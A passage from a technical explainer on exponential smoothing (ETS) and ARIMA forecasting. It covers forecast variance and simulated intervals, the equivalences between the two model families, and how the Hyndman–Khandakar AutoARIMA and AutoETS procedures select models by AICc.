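The traditional range of 0 to 1 for smoothing parameters can be too wide for seasonal models. Hyndman, Akram and Archibald (2017), in *Invertibility conditions for exponential smoothing models*, found that keeping all the parameters within this range does not always produce an invertible model. *Parameter space of the Holt-Winters’ model* (1990) examined 406 monthly series and concluded that the problem matters in practice. In a non-invertible model, values from the distant past can affect the forecasts much more than recent ones. A program that checks only for this range may therefore return a seasonal benchmark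 with this fault.

### Forecast variance and simulated intervals

For ETS(A,N,N), we can find the forecast variance by writing out the future value:

$$y_{T+h}=\ell_T+\alpha(\varepsilon_{T+1}+\dots+\varepsilon_{T+h-1})+\varepsilon_{T+h}$$

The forecast is $\ell_T$, so the innovations make up the whole error. The last one counts in full, and each of the h − 1 before it counts only through its effect on the level. Adding up the variances gives:

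$$\text{Var}(y_{T+h}-\hat y_{T+h})=\sigma^2[1+\alpha^2(h-1)]$$

When α = 1, the h-step forecast variance of simple exponential smoothing is hσ², the same as for a random walk. When α is smaller, the variance grows more slowly with h. Gardner criticises the common shortcut of multiplying the one-step standard deviation by the square root of h, because this is correct only for a random walk. With α = 0.2, the standard deviation at ten steps is 1.17 times the one-step figure, but the shortcut gives 3.16 times.

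In the six-value example with α = 0.5, the root mean square of the last five errors is 3.79. The 95% interval is 108.3 ± 7.4 one step ahead and 108.3 ± 9.8 four steps ahead. The naive forecast had intervals of ± 6.0 and ± 12.0, so the smoothing interval starts wider and grows more slowly. It is also too low, because the errors average 3.3, not zero as the model assumes.

A slope adds uncertainty, since an error in it accumulates at every step. For Holt's method with additive errors, the variance is:

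$$\sigma^2\left[1+(h-1)\left\{\alpha^2+\alpha\beta h+\tfrac16\beta^2h(2h-1)\right\}\right]$$

At long horizons this grows with the cube of h. Damping slows it down considerably. The table gives the standard deviation of the forecast error as a multiple of σ, with α = 0.5, β = 0.1 and φ = 0.8 where they apply:

| Model | 1 step | 4 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETS(A,N,N) | 1 | 1.32 | 1.80 | 3.64 |
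| ETS(A,Ad,N) | 1 | 1.49 | 2.46 | 6.17 |
| ETS(A,A,N) | 1 | 1.58 | 3.26 | 23.2 |

Additive seasonality adds a term that rises only when the horizon enters a new cycle, as with the seasonal naive forecast. For ETS(A,N,A), the term inside the brackets is γk(2α + γ), where k is the number of complete cycles in the first h − 1 steps.

All six models with additive errors and no multiplicative components have exact formulas for the forecast variance, and their forecasts follow a normal distribution. Gardner describes two further groups with known variances: the same six models with multiplicative errors, and the models with multiplicative seasonality and an additive trend, a damped additive trend or no trend. In these two groups, the forecast distributions are not exactly normal beyond one step, and some exact intervals are so tedious to calculate that forecasters use approximations. With multiplicative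 seasonality and errors, the interval width varies with the season. If December has a seasonal factor of 1.5 and June has one of 0.75, the December interval is about twice as wide at a similar level and horizon.

Models with a multiplicative trend need simulation. Hyndman and Khandakar mention one for annual US electricity generation, ETS(M,Md,N), for which no formula was available. The procedure is as follows:

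1. Start from the latest level, slope and seasonal estimates.
2. Draw a random innovation, either from a normal distribution or from the model's own residuals.
3. Calculate the next observation, update the states and continue to the last horizon.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and at each horizon take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the 95% interval.

Simulation works for every stable model and is useful even when a formula exists. Drawing the errors from the residuals avoids the assumption that they are normal. A firm ordering stock for the next four weeks can also sum the four weeks within each simulated path to get an interval for the total, which it cannot get by adding the limits of four separate intervals.

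Software normally computes point forecasts by setting future innovations to zero. If the trend or seasonality is multiplicative, these forecasts differ slightly from the mean of the simulated paths from the second step onwards.

ETS prediction intervals tend to be too narrow, partly for the same reasons as ARIMA intervals. Gardner notes that simulated intervals were too narrow on the series from two forecasting competitions, and he expects the same of intervals computed from formulas, because the formulas assume normal errors.

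### Intermittent demand, long seasonal cycles and level shifts

Many spare parts and slow-moving products have no sales in most periods. Suppose a shop sells 6 units of a product every fourth week and none in between, an average of 1.5 a week. With α = 0.2, the simple smoothing forecast eventually settles into a cycle, falling from 2.03 just after each sale to 1.04 just before the next, so it is highest when the next sale is furthest away. If the shop reorders after each sale, it always uses a forecast 36% above average demand. Multiplicative models are unsuitable because the data contain zeros.

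Croston's method, which Gardner reviews, separately smooths the size of the non-zero demands and the time between them, then divides the smoothed size by the smoothed time. Here the forecast is 6 / 4 = 1.5 for every week. This is an average rate and does not predict when the next sale will occur. *Forecasting with Exponential Smoothing* (Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, 2008), the standard book on the state space approach, has a separate chapter on models for count data.

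Standard ETS models also allow only one seasonal cycle. Half-hourly electricity demand has a daily cycle of 48 observations and a weekly one of 336. A model with m = 336 can represent both, but it has 335 free seasonal starting states and updates each seasonal state only once a week. Taylor instead added a second seasonal equation to the Holt–Winters method, so that one equation tracks the daily cycle and the other tracks the weekly cycle. The errors were still autocorrelated, so Taylor added an autoregressive term for them. According to Gardner, the resulting method was more accurate than both the standard method and an ARIMA model with two seasonal cycles.

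A single long cycle is difficult for the same reason. Daily data with a yearly pattern need 364 free seasonal effects, and each gets only one new observation a year. With γ = 0.2, the original estimate for a given day still has about a third of the weight after five years. The model also treats 3 March and 4 March as unrelated, although a smooth curve would describe most yearly patterns with far fewer parameters.

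Simple exponential smoothing adjusts slowly to abrupt changes in level because it corrects only part of each error. If a series jumps from 100 to 150 and stays there, the forecast with α = 0.2 is still 5.4 too low after ten new observations. A higher α shortens the delay but makes the forecasts noisier when the level hasn't changed. A single large jump in the training data can therefore push the fitted α above the value that suits the rest of the series.

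Holt's method also wrongly treats part of the jump as a trend. With α = 0.5, β = 0.1, a level of 100 and no slope, the first observation of 150 raises the level to 125 and the slope to 5. The forecast for ten steps ahead is 175, well above 150. Damping the trend with φ = 0.8 lowers this forecast to 143.

If a firm knows about a change in advance, such as a price cut, it can adjust its forecasts. Gardner reports that Williams and Miller recommend including the expected effect in the forecast equation and updating as usual, so that only the unexpected part of the change is treated as an error. An automatic benchmark lacks this information, so it adjusts to the new level one observation at a time.

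## Where the two families coincide and where they differ

On the six values, ARIMA(0,1,1) with θ = −0.5 and simple exponential smoothing with α = 0.5 gave the same forecasts. They are the same model written in two ways, as are several other pairs of ARIMA and ETS models. Other models belong to only one family.

### Simple smoothing is ARIMA(0,1,1)

In ETS(A,N,N), each observation is the previous level plus an innovation. Subtracting the same equation one step earlier gives:

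$$y_t-y_{t-1}=(\ell_{t-1}-\ell_{t-2})+\varepsilon_t-\varepsilon_{t-1}$$

The bracket is the latest change in the level, which is $\alpha\varepsilon_{t-1}$. Substituting it in removes the level from the equation:

$$y_t-y_{t-1}=\varepsilon_t+(\alpha-1)\varepsilon_{t-1}$$

This is ARIMA(0,1,1) with θ = α − 1. (SAS's *Forecasting Process Details* has θ = 1 − α because of its opposite sign convention.) With α = 0.5, θ is −0.5. The sixth value was 109, its forecast was 107.625 and the error was 1.375, so the two versions of the next forecast are:

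$$\text{ARIMA: } 109-0.5(1.375)=108.3125$$

$$\text{Smoothing: } 107.625+0.5(1.375)=108.3125$$

ARIMA(0,1,1) with θ = −0.5 and simple exponential smoothing with α = 0.5 give the same point forecasts. The ARIMA forecast is the latest observation minus half the latest forecast error, and the smoothing forecast is the previous forecast plus half that error. These are equal because the error is the difference between the observation and the previous forecast. The prediction intervals also agree, because a shock raises all later values by 1 + θ times its size in the ARIMA model and by α times its size in the smoothing model. Both factors are 0.5, so the forecast variance is the same.

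### When simple smoothing is the best possible forecast

Economists had their own reason to study this method. Under Milton Friedman's adaptive expectations, people revise an expectation by a fixed share of their latest error, which is simple smoothing. QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* describes how John Muth worked backwards in 1960, looking for the kind of series for which this would be the optimal forecast. The answer was a random walk observed with noise:

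$$y_t=x_t+\eta_t,\qquad x_t=x_{t-1}+\nu_t$$

The shock $\nu_t$ is permanent and $\eta_t$ lasts one period. Muth also showed that the best forecast is the same at every horizon, because each forecast is an estimate of the permanent part, x.

The link to ARIMA takes one more difference. As Pollock, in *The Integrated Moving-Average Model IMA(1, 1)*, derives, the changes in y are $\nu_t+\eta_t-\eta_{t-1}$, and they behave like a first-order moving average. Neighbouring changes share one noise term with opposite signs, and changes further apart share nothing. If q is the variance of ν divided by the variance of η, the lag-1 autocorrelation is −1/(2 + q). Setting this equal to θ/(1 + θ²), with θ = α − 1, gives:

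$$q=\frac{\alpha^2}{1-\alpha}$$

The optimal α is 0.2 when the variance of the changes in x is 0.05 times the variance of the observation noise, and 0.9 when it is 8.1 times. The noisier the observations are relative to the movements of x, the less a forecaster should react to the latest observation.

Muth assumed an infinitely long history. Gardner reports that Satchell and Timmermann derived the optimal weights for a finite history and found that exponentially declining weights remain a good approximation unless q is exceptionally small.

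In Muth's model α cannot exceed 1, whereas the ARIMA version allows any value between 0 and 2. In *Statistical Foundations of Exponential Smoothing*, Snyder (1988) argues for the wider range. Brenner had rejected values above 1 because they amplify randomness, but Snyder replies that without such a value, forecasts of a business series with a pronounced cycle may lag behind the data.

Averaging can have the same effect. If a price follows a random walk from day to day, the changes in its monthly averages have a lag-1 autocorrelation of nearly 0.25. The matching θ is 0.27, so the best α is 1.27. A program that caps α at 1 can do no better than the naive forecast, and its one-step error variance is about 7% higher than with the best α.

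### Holt's method and the damped trend

We can derive both trend models at once, because Holt's method is the damped trend with φ = 1. In ETS(A,Ad,N), the first difference is:

$$y'_t=\phi b_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t+(\alpha-1)\varepsilon_{t-1}$$

The slope is still in the equation. Since $b_{t-1}-\phi b_{t-2}=\beta\varepsilon_{t-1}$, subtracting φ times the previous difference removes it:

$$y'_t-\phi y'_{t-1}=\varepsilon_t+(\alpha+\phi\beta-1-\phi)\varepsilon_{t-1}+\phi(1-\alpha)\varepsilon_{t-2}$$

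The damped trend model is an ARIMA(1,1,2) whose autoregressive coefficient is the damping parameter φ, as Gardner and McKenzie noted when they introduced the method. When φ = 1, the series is differenced twice and the model becomes ARIMA(0,2,2), with θ₁ = α + β − 2 and θ₂ = 1 − α.

The Holt example on the six values had α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, so θ₁ = −1.4 and θ₂ = 0.5. Its last two errors were 0.79 and −2.86. The ARIMA recursion gives:

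$$\hat y_7=2(109)-110-1.4(-2.86)+0.5(0.79)=112.40$$

Holt's final level and slope were 110.43 and 1.97, which also add up to 112.40.

Robert Brown's double exponential smoothing, an older trend method, has only one parameter. SAS lists it as an ARIMA(0,2,2) model whose moving average polynomial is a perfect square. With a parameter of 0.3, that polynomial is (1 − 0.7B)² = 1 − 1.4B + 0.49B², so Brown's method would give almost the same forecasts as Holt's in this example.

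Gardner counts at least six ARIMA models as special cases of the damped trend method, including the random walk and ARIMA(1,1,0). The earlier ARIMA(1,1,0) example with φ = 0.5 is the damped trend with α = β = 1. At those values the level is the last observation and the slope is the last change, so the two models give the same forecasts.

### Additive seasonality needs only one difference

In ETS(A,N,A), an observation is the previous level plus the seasonal effect from one cycle earlier plus an innovation. Subtract the value from the same season one cycle before:

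$$y_t-y_{t-m}=(\ell_{t-1}-\ell_{t-m-1})+(s_{t-m}-s_{t-2m})+\varepsilon_t-\varepsilon_{t-m}$$

Over m steps the level changes by α times the sum of m innovations. The seasonal effect changes once, by $\gamma\varepsilon_{t-m}$. Collecting terms leaves:

$$y_t-y_{t-m}=\varepsilon_t+\alpha\varepsilon_{t-1}+\dots+\alpha\varepsilon_{t-m+1}+(\alpha+\gamma-1)\varepsilon_{t-m}$$

The right side is a moving average of order m, which is stationary, so the model is ARIMA(0,0,m)(0,1,0)<sub>m</sub>. The equivalence table in OTexts has ARIMA(0,1,m)(0,1,0)<sub>m</sub>, with a further first difference that the model does not need. For quarterly data with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, taking that difference anyway multiplies both sides by (1 − B):

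$$(1+0.5B+0.5B^2+0.5B^3-0.3B^4)(1-B)=1-0.5B-0.8B^4+0.3B^5$$

The moving average now has order m + 1, as in SAS's version of the equivalence. Its coefficients sum to zero, so it is non-invertible, like the white noise differenced once too often in the section on stationarity. Cancelling (1 − B) from both sides restores the shorter model.

The spare factor comes from the smoothing equations. Moving a constant between the level and the seasonal effects, as in the earlier correction for drifting seasonal estimates, leaves the forecasts unchanged, so the data cannot determine the two separately. Hyndman, Akram and Archibald (*The admissible parameter space for exponential smoothing models*, 2007) found that, as usually written, all seasonal smoothing models are unstable for this reason. The instability distorts the state estimates but does not affect the forecasts.

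Adding an undamped slope, as in ETS(A,A,A), does make the extra difference necessary. A damped slope adds an autoregressive term instead. The full set of equivalences is:

| ETS model | ARIMA model | Moving average coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| ETS(A,N,N) | ARIMA(0,1,1) | θ₁ = α − 1 |
| ETS(A,A,N) | ARIMA(0,2,2) | θ₁ = α + β − 2; θ₂ = 1 − α |
| ETS(A,Ad,N) | ARIMA(1,1,2) | θ₁ = α + φβ − 1 − φ; θ₂ = φ(1 − α) |
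| ETS(A,N,A) | ARIMA(0,0,m)(0,1,0)<sub>m</sub> | α at lags 1 to m − 1; α + γ − 1 at lag m |
| ETS(A,A,A) | ARIMA(0,1,m+1)(0,1,0)<sub>m</sub> | α + β − 1 at lag 1; β at lags 2 to m − 1; β + γ − 1 at lag m; 1 − α − γ at lag m + 1 |
| ETS(A,Ad,A) | ARIMA(1,0,m+1)(0,1,0)<sub>m</sub> | α + φβ − φ at lag 1; α(1 − φ) + φβ at lags 2 to m − 1; the same plus γ − 1 at lag m; φ(1 − α − γ) at lag m + 1 |

For monthly data, ETS(A,A,A) has thirteen moving average coefficients, all determined by three smoothing parameters. Gardner doubts that an analyst using the Box–Jenkins procedure would ever arrive at such a model.

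The airline model, the usual ARIMA choice for monthly data, comes close to matching an ETS model but is not in the table. Its moving-average coefficients at lags 2 to 11 are zero, so a matching ETS(A,A,A) model would need β = 0. For the passenger data, matching the coefficients at lags 1 and 12 would then require α = 0.598 and γ = 0.443. With these values, the ETS model's coefficient at lag 13 would be −0.04, but the airline model's is 0.22.

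### Neither family contains the other

Simple smoothing and the other models in the table are special cases of ARIMA, but the rest of the ETS family is not. OTexts calls it a myth that ARIMA is the more general family. A textbook on demand forecasting gives the reasoning behind this belief, which is that ARIMA should forecast at least as well as simple smoothing because it includes simple smoothing as a special case.

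ARIMA models are linear in past values and errors, so they cannot have a multiplicative trend or multiplicative seasonality. ETS models with multiplicative errors also have no ARIMA equivalent, even without a trend or seasonality. For example, ETS(M,N,N) can give the same point forecasts as ARIMA(0,1,1), but its prediction intervals widen as the level rises.

Fitting ARIMA to the logarithms of a series captures some of the multiplicative effects that ETS can model, but it makes the trend, seasonality and error all multiplicative. ETS(M,A,M) can combine proportional seasonal swings with straight-line growth. If a series has risen from 100 to 110 in a year, continuing the straight line for another ten years gives 210, while continuing the same growth in logarithms gives 285.

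Only ARIMA includes stationary models. Every ETS model has at least one unit root, so none can describe a series that returns to a fixed mean. ETS also has no counterpart to the AR(2) cycle in Egypt's exports. An ARIMA model with a constant can forecast growth that gradually returns to its historical average, whereas the ETS damped trend always shrinks growth to zero.

Gardner reports that in 1985 many forecasters dismissed exponential smoothing as a special case of ARIMA, and argues that the state space models behind it have since become the broader class. Which class is broader depends on which models one counts. Snyder proved that any linear smoothing method with a single source of error has an ARIMA form, and credits Pearlman with proving the converse, so a forecaster free to design new states could write every ARIMA model as a form of smoothing. But an ETS program searches only the named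 combinations of error, trend and season, which exclude most ARIMA models.

### Why equivalent models can give different forecasts

Even where ARIMA contains the right smoothing model, an ARIMA program still has to select it. Gardner describes a 2001 simulation in which Hyndman generated series from an ARIMA(0,1,1) process and used AIC to choose among ARIMA(0,1,1), ARIMA(1,1,0) and ARIMA(1,1,1), each with and without a constant. The chosen models had significantly larger mean squared errors than simple smoothing because selection by AIC sometimes produced the wrong model, and the problem was worse when the errors were not normally distributed. Simple smoothing was the right method for these series and was fixed in advance, so the simulation measures the accuracy lost in selecting a model and does not rank the two families.

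Starting values can also make two versions of one model give different forecasts. Simple smoothing with α = 0.2 on the six values forecasts 105.1 from a starting level of 100. If a program estimates the starting level by least squares, it starts at 104.9 and forecasts 106.3. The equivalent ARIMA(0,1,1) forecasts 105.1 if its software sets the first residual to zero, and 106.3 if it uses the exact likelihood. The difference would disappear in a long series.

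Programs may also restrict the parameters differently. For the averaged random walk, an ARIMA program can fit θ = 0.27, but an ETS program with the traditional limits cannot go above α = 1.

### Long-run forecasts

The choice of family matters most at long horizons, and most clearly for a mean-reverting series. The colour measurements from the industrial process had a mean of 74.33, φ = 0.5705 and a last value of 67. If we fit simple smoothing to a long series of this kind by minimising one-step errors, α comes out at about 0.62. Suppose the level was at the mean before the last observation. The forecasts are then:

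| Steps ahead | AR(1) | Simple smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.1 | 69.8 |
| 2 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 5 | 73.9 | 69.8 |
| 10 | 74.3 | 69.8 |

If the AR(1) parameters are known, simple smoothing has an error variance 18% higher than the AR(1) model one step ahead and 70% higher at long horizons. The small increase at one step helps explain Gardner's observation that simple smoothing performs well on many series that do not follow its model.

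On a trending series, both families can produce a straight-line forecast, but they may estimate its slope differently. Suppose a series has grown by about 1 per step for 50 steps and then by about 3 per step for another 50. An ARIMA(0,1,0) model with a constant uses the average slope, 2, so it adds 40 over the next 20 steps. Holt's method gives more weight to recent changes, so it adds nearly 60 unless its trend-smoothing parameter β is very small. An ARIMA model that differences the series twice can also follow the new slope. The model with a constant will do better if the recent acceleration was temporary, and its prediction intervals widen much more slowly.

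For a seasonal series, ETS forecasts repeat the latest seasonal pattern indefinitely around a level that is flat, sloping or damped. ARIMA forecasts do much the same if the model includes seasonal differencing. Otherwise, their seasonal pattern fades unless the forecaster adds fixed monthly effects.

### Two textbook comparisons

OTexts compares automatically chosen models from each family on two Australian series. For the annual population series, the programs refit their models at each forecast origin, starting with ten years of data, and forecast one year ahead. ETS had a root mean squared error of 0.0774 million, while ARIMA's was 0.194 million, two and a half times as large. Holt's method with additive errors, an obvious candidate for this series, is also an ARIMA(0,2,2) model, so the ARIMA program did poorly even though a suitable model was available.

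The gap in mean absolute error is much smaller, 0.0543 million for ETS against 0.0789 million for ARIMA, which suggests that a few large errors account for most of the difference. The annual data from 1960 to 2017 give 48 forecasts. If ARIMA had missed by about 1.2 million people in one year and had errors like those of ETS in every other year, that would reproduce both gaps almost exactly.

The second series is quarterly cement production. OTexts fits the models to data from 1988 to 2007 and forecasts the next ten quarters:

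| | ARIMA(1,0,1)(2,1,1)<sub>4</sub> with drift | ETS(M,N,M) |
|---|---|---|
| Training RMSE (thousand tonnes) | 100 | 103 |
| Test RMSE (thousand tonnes) | 216 | 222 |
| Test MASE | 1.27 | 1.30 |
| AICc | 942.7 | 1106 |

ARIMA is about 3% more accurate on the test data. The much larger gap in AICc is meaningless, because the two programs compute the likelihood differently. An earlier edition, OTexts' *ARIMA vs ETS*, fits models of the same two forms to the same 20 years of data, but in millions of tonnes instead of thousands, and gets an AICc gap of 107 points instead of 163. The ARIMA likelihood covers only 76 of the 80 values, so changing the units shifts the two scores by different amounts, as it did for models differenced a different number of times.

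The earlier edition also uses a longer test period of 25 quarters, over which ETS is more accurate, with a root mean squared error of 184 thousand tonnes against 200 thousand for ARIMA. The ARIMA forecasts continue growth of roughly 40 thousand tonnes a year, whereas ETS(M,N,M) has no trend, so its forecasts repeat the same seasonal pattern every year. A halt in production growth would explain the reversal.

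Both test periods provide less evidence than you would expect from their number of quarters, because all the forecasts start from the end of 2007 and a single misjudgement of the level or trend affects many of the errors in the same direction. Ranking the families on cement alone would require a rolling-origin test, and even then the ranking might not hold for another product.

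## How AutoARIMA and AutoETS choose a model

At ten minutes per series, choosing ARIMA models by hand for the 100,000 series in the M4 competition would take one analyst about eight working years. Many businesses have the same problem on a smaller scale because they must forecast more than a thousand products every month. In 2008, Hyndman and Khandakar published two programs that choose a model automatically, one for ARIMA and one for ETS, and most AutoARIMA and AutoETS benchmarks today follow their procedures.

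### The Box–Jenkins procedure

Box and Jenkins left the choice of p and q to the analyst, who reads them off two plots. One shows the autocorrelations at successive lags. The other shows the partial autocorrelations, which measure the relationship between values k steps apart after removing the effect of the values in between. In an AR(1) model with φ = 0.5, the autocorrelation at lag 2 is 0.25, but only because both values are related to the one between them. The partial autocorrelation at lag 2 is therefore zero:

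$$\frac{r_2-r_1^2}{1-r_1^2}=\frac{0.25-0.5^2}{1-0.5^2}=0$$

An MA(1) model with θ = 0.5 has the opposite pattern. Its autocorrelations are 0.4 at lag 1 and zero at lag 2, which makes the partial autocorrelation at lag 2 equal to −0.19. The general rules are:

| Model for the differenced series | Autocorrelations | Partial autocorrelations |
|---|---|---|
| AR(p) | Fade gradually or in waves | Stop after lag p |
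| MA(q) | Stop after lag q | Fade gradually or in waves |
| Both kinds of term | Fade | Fade |

In practice, "stop" means staying within ±1.96/√T, which is ±0.26 for 58 annual observations. Even white noise goes outside these limits at about one lag in twenty. If the model has both AR and MA terms, the plots do not show p or q.

For Egypt's exports, the autocorrelations fade in waves and the last large partial autocorrelation is at lag 4, so an analyst would try ARIMA(4,0,0). The automatic program in OTexts chose ARIMA(2,0,1), which fits almost equally well. An analyst could not have identified this model from the autocorrelation plots because it has both autoregressive and moving-average terms.

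After estimating a model, the analyst checks its residuals, usually with a Ljung–Box test. The test's degrees of freedom are the number of lags minus the number of fitted coefficients, so a test with ten lags and three coefficients has seven.

Hyndman and Khandakar's program automates only the middle of this procedure, choosing p, q and the number of differences. According to OTexts, the user still has to plot the data, consider a transformation and check the residuals. Nobody does this by hand for thousands of series, so some models in a large benchmark will have residuals that an analyst would have rejected.

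### The AICc formula

Adding a parameter to a model can only raise its maximum likelihood, so likelihood alone would always favour the largest model. Both programs use AICc by default, which adds a correction for short series to the AIC:

$$\text{AICc}=-2\log L+2k+\frac{2k(k+1)}{T-k-1}$$

Here k is the number of estimated parameters, including the innovation variance. For ARIMA, T is the number of observations left after differencing. The last term approaches zero as the series gets longer, but it can dominate in short series.

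The six-value series has five changes: 4, −1, 5, 2 and −1. A random walk without drift has one parameter, the variance, and −2 log L is 25.4. Adding a drift of 1.8 lowers it to 23.3. The model with drift has a slightly lower AIC, 27.3 compared with 27.4, so AIC selects it. AICc adds 6 to the AIC of the model with drift and 1.3 to that of the model without, which gives 33.3 and 28.7, so AICc selects the model without drift. This agrees with the earlier calculation that an average change of 1.8 could easily be due to chance.

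Forecasters could instead hold back some data and choose the model with the smallest errors on that data, but a single short series often provides too few test errors for a reliable choice.

### The Hyndman–Khandakar algorithm

The program chooses an ARIMA model as follows:

1. It decides on a seasonal difference, which current versions in R base on the seasonal strength rule described earlier.
2. It takes up to two ordinary differences, repeating the KPSS test until the test no longer rejects stationarity.
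3. It fits four starting models: ARIMA(2,d,2), ARIMA(0,d,0), ARIMA(1,d,0) and ARIMA(0,d,1). For seasonal data, it also gives the first model one seasonal term of each kind, the third a seasonal autoregressive term and the fourth a seasonal moving average term.
4. If the differencing leaves room for a constant, it includes one in all four models and also tries ARIMA(0,d,0) without it.
5. It takes the model with the lowest AICc and tries its neighbours, which have p, q or both changed by one. It treats the seasonal orders in the same way, and it also tries adding or removing the constant.
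6. It moves to a better model as soon as it finds one, and stops when no neighbour has a lower AICc.

OTexts illustrates the search with a grid of p and q values in which ARIMA(2,d,2) has the lowest AICc of the starting models. The search moves from there to (3,3) and then to (4,2). No neighbour of (4,2) has a lower AICc, so the program returns that model without having fitted most of the grid.

We can trace a smaller search by hand on the six values, taking one difference. For series with fewer than ten observations, the R program starts from p = q = 1 instead of 2. The starting models score as follows:

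| Model | Drift | k | −2 log L | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA(1,1,1) | Yes | 4 | | Infinite |
| ARIMA(0,1,0) | Yes | 2 | 23.3 | 33.3 |
| ARIMA(1,1,0) | Yes | 3 | 21.4 | 51.4 |
| ARIMA(0,1,1) | Yes | 3 | 20.0 | Rejected |
| ARIMA(0,1,0) | No | 1 | 25.4 | 28.7 |

With five changes and four parameters, the AICc formula divides by zero, which rules out ARIMA(1,1,1) with drift. The likelihood of ARIMA(0,1,1) with drift is highest at θ = −1, where the model is non-invertible, so the program rejects it. Of the remaining models, the random walk without drift has the lowest AICc. Adding either an autoregressive or a moving average term to it raises the AICc to 35.4, and with both terms the penalties alone total 30 points. The search therefore ends with the naive forecast.

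R's auto.arima function does not try those last three models. Its source code, Hyndman's *R/newarima2.R* (2026), leaves the constant switched on when the model without one wins the opening round, so the neighbours it tries all include a constant. The function can therefore miss ARIMA(1,1,0) without drift when that model is only slightly better than a random walk. The loss in AICc is likely to be small, but the search differs from the one in the textbook.

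### Constants and roots near the unit circle

AutoARIMA allows a constant only if it has taken at most one difference in total, counting both ordinary and seasonal differences. This rules out the quadratic trends that a constant produces after two differences.

It also rejects models that are barely stationary or barely invertible. Stationarity and invertibility require every root of the model's polynomials to have an absolute value greater than 1. The 2008 version required at least 1.001, and the current R code requires at least 1.01. For an AR(1) model, whose root is 1/φ, the current limit excludes values of φ above 0.99.

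The same limit is much stricter for seasonal coefficients. In a monthly model with one seasonal moving average term, the factor 1 + ΘB<sup>12</sup> has twelve roots, each at distance |Θ|<sup>−1/12</sup> from zero. Requiring a distance of at least 1.01 excludes values of Θ beyond ±0.887, whereas the old limit excluded only those beyond ±0.988. For weekly data with a yearly cycle, the current limit excludes values beyond ±0.60.

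This affects series with a stable seasonal pattern. If the pattern hardly changes from year to year, a seasonal difference removes more than necessary, and the estimated Θ is close to −1. For a monthly series with Θ = −0.95, the program has to discard the airline model, even if it has the lowest AICc, and choose another.

### Automatic ETS

The ETS family is small enough to try in full, so the automatic procedure fits every permitted combination of error, trend and season by maximum likelihood and returns the one with the lowest AICc. The method comes from a 2002 paper by Hyndman, Koehler, Snyder and Grose, according to Hyndman's *R/ets.R*, the source code of the R function ets.

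By default, it leaves out multiplicative trends and the combinations with infinite forecast variance. The number of candidates then depends on the data:

| Data | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Positive, seasonal | 15 |
| Positive, non-seasonal | 6 |
| With zeros or negative values, seasonal | 6 |
| With zeros or negative values, non-seasonal | 3 |

For each candidate, the program adjusts the smoothing parameters and starting states together. It keeps α, β and γ between 0.0001 and 0.9999 and φ between 0.8 and 0.98. The ETS model that OTexts fitted to cement production has a γ of 0.0001, the lower limit. The program also keeps the parameters within the admissible range, which prevents the non-invertible seasonal models described earlier.

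AICc penalizes a seasonal model heavily for its starting states. With monthly data, ETS(A,N,A) has 15 parameters (α, γ, the variance, a starting level and eleven seasonal effects), while ETS(A,N,N) has three. With three years of data, the penalties are 54 and 6.75 points, so AutoETS chooses the seasonal model only if it reduces the sum of squared errors by at least 73%. The required reduction is 21% with ten years of data and 97% with two, so AutoETS will usually leave the seasonal pattern out of a model fitted to two years of data, even when there is one.

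If the seasonal period is above 24, ets ignores seasonality and issues a warning. An ETS benchmark on weekly data with a seasonal period of 52 is therefore non-seasonal, which a reader may not notice if the author reports only "ETS".

### Why AICc cannot choose between the two families

Forecasters can use AICc to compare ETS models with one another, or ARIMA models that have the same differencing. They cannot use it to choose between an ETS and an ARIMA model because the programs compute the likelihood differently.

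In the cement example from the previous section, ARIMA had an AICc of 942.7 and ETS had 1106. Part of the gap comes from constant terms that the ETS program leaves out of the likelihood:

$$T\,(\log 2\pi-\log T+1)$$

Omitting these terms does not affect comparisons between ETS models fitted to the same data, because the terms are the same for every model. With 80 observations, they total −124, so including them would lower the ETS score to about 982.

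ARIMA has an advantage of its own, because its likelihood covers only the 76 values left after seasonal differencing. Each value adds about 12 points to −2 log L, so four more values would raise the ARIMA score to roughly 990. These two rough corrections remove the gap between the scores. The scores are still not properly comparable, because the ETS likelihood treats the starting states as estimated parameters and the ARIMA likelihood does not. Errors on held-out data are a sounder basis for choosing a model, since they do not depend on how a program defines the likelihood.

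### Four models with almost the same score

OTexts uses the Central African Republic's annual exports, as a share of GDP, to compare manual and automatic selection. After one difference, the partial autocorrelations suggest ARIMA(2,1,0) and the autocorrelations suggest ARIMA(0,1,3). The default search returns a third model, and a larger search returns a fourth:

| Model | How it was chosen | Innovation variance | AICc | BIC |
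|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA(3,1,0) | Larger search | 6.52 | 275 | 282 |
| ARIMA(2,1,0) | Partial autocorrelations | 6.71 | 275 | 281 |
| ARIMA(0,1,3) | Autocorrelations | 6.54 | 275 | 282 |
| ARIMA(2,1,2) | Default search | 6.42 | 275 | 284 |

The models are listed in order of unrounded AICc, so the default search found the worst of the four. It probably got stuck at ARIMA(2,1,2), one of its starting models. Each of the other three differs from that model by two in p or q. The search changes p and q by at most one at a time, so it could reach them only through an intermediate model that also had a lower AICc than ARIMA(2,1,2).

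The loss was tiny, because all four scores round to 275 and so differ by at most 1 point. When two models differ by Δ in AICc, the data give the worse one exp(−Δ/2) times the support of the better one, so the worst of the four has at least 61% of the support of the best. The data therefore don't settle which model is right. BIC, a similar score that adds a penalty of about 4 points per parameter here instead of 2, ranks ARIMA(2,1,0) first.

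Different ARIMA models can forecast a series about equally well, even when it is unclear which model is best. For monthly corticosteroid sales, OTexts fitted 16 ARIMA models and compared their forecasts for the last two years. The root mean squared error ranged from 0.0619 to 0.0668, a spread of 8%. The error was 0.0630 for the model chosen by the default search, 0.0628 for the one chosen by the larger search, and 0.0621 for the authors' own choice. This result covers one test period for one series, but it suggests that a more thorough search may improve accuracy very little.

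Model selection can hurt forecasts more when the series is short. In simulations by Ebrahim and colleagues, AutoARIMA and AutoETS had their largest failures when the series covered only two seasonal cycles, and both programs fell back to non-seasonal models.

### Software and default settings

The original programs are in the R package forecast. According to RDocumentation's *forecast*, the newer R package fable implements many of the same models. fable's ETS function also selects by AICc and excludes models with infinite variance by default.

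By default, the R package forecast limits the ARIMA orders p and q to 5 each and P and Q to 2 each, and its stepwise search stops after 94 models. Ebrahim and colleagues describe the same limits on the individual orders in the Python package StatsForecast, along with a limit of 5 on the sum of all four. In forecast, the limit on the sum applies only to the full search.

Other packages differ in ways that can change the chosen model:

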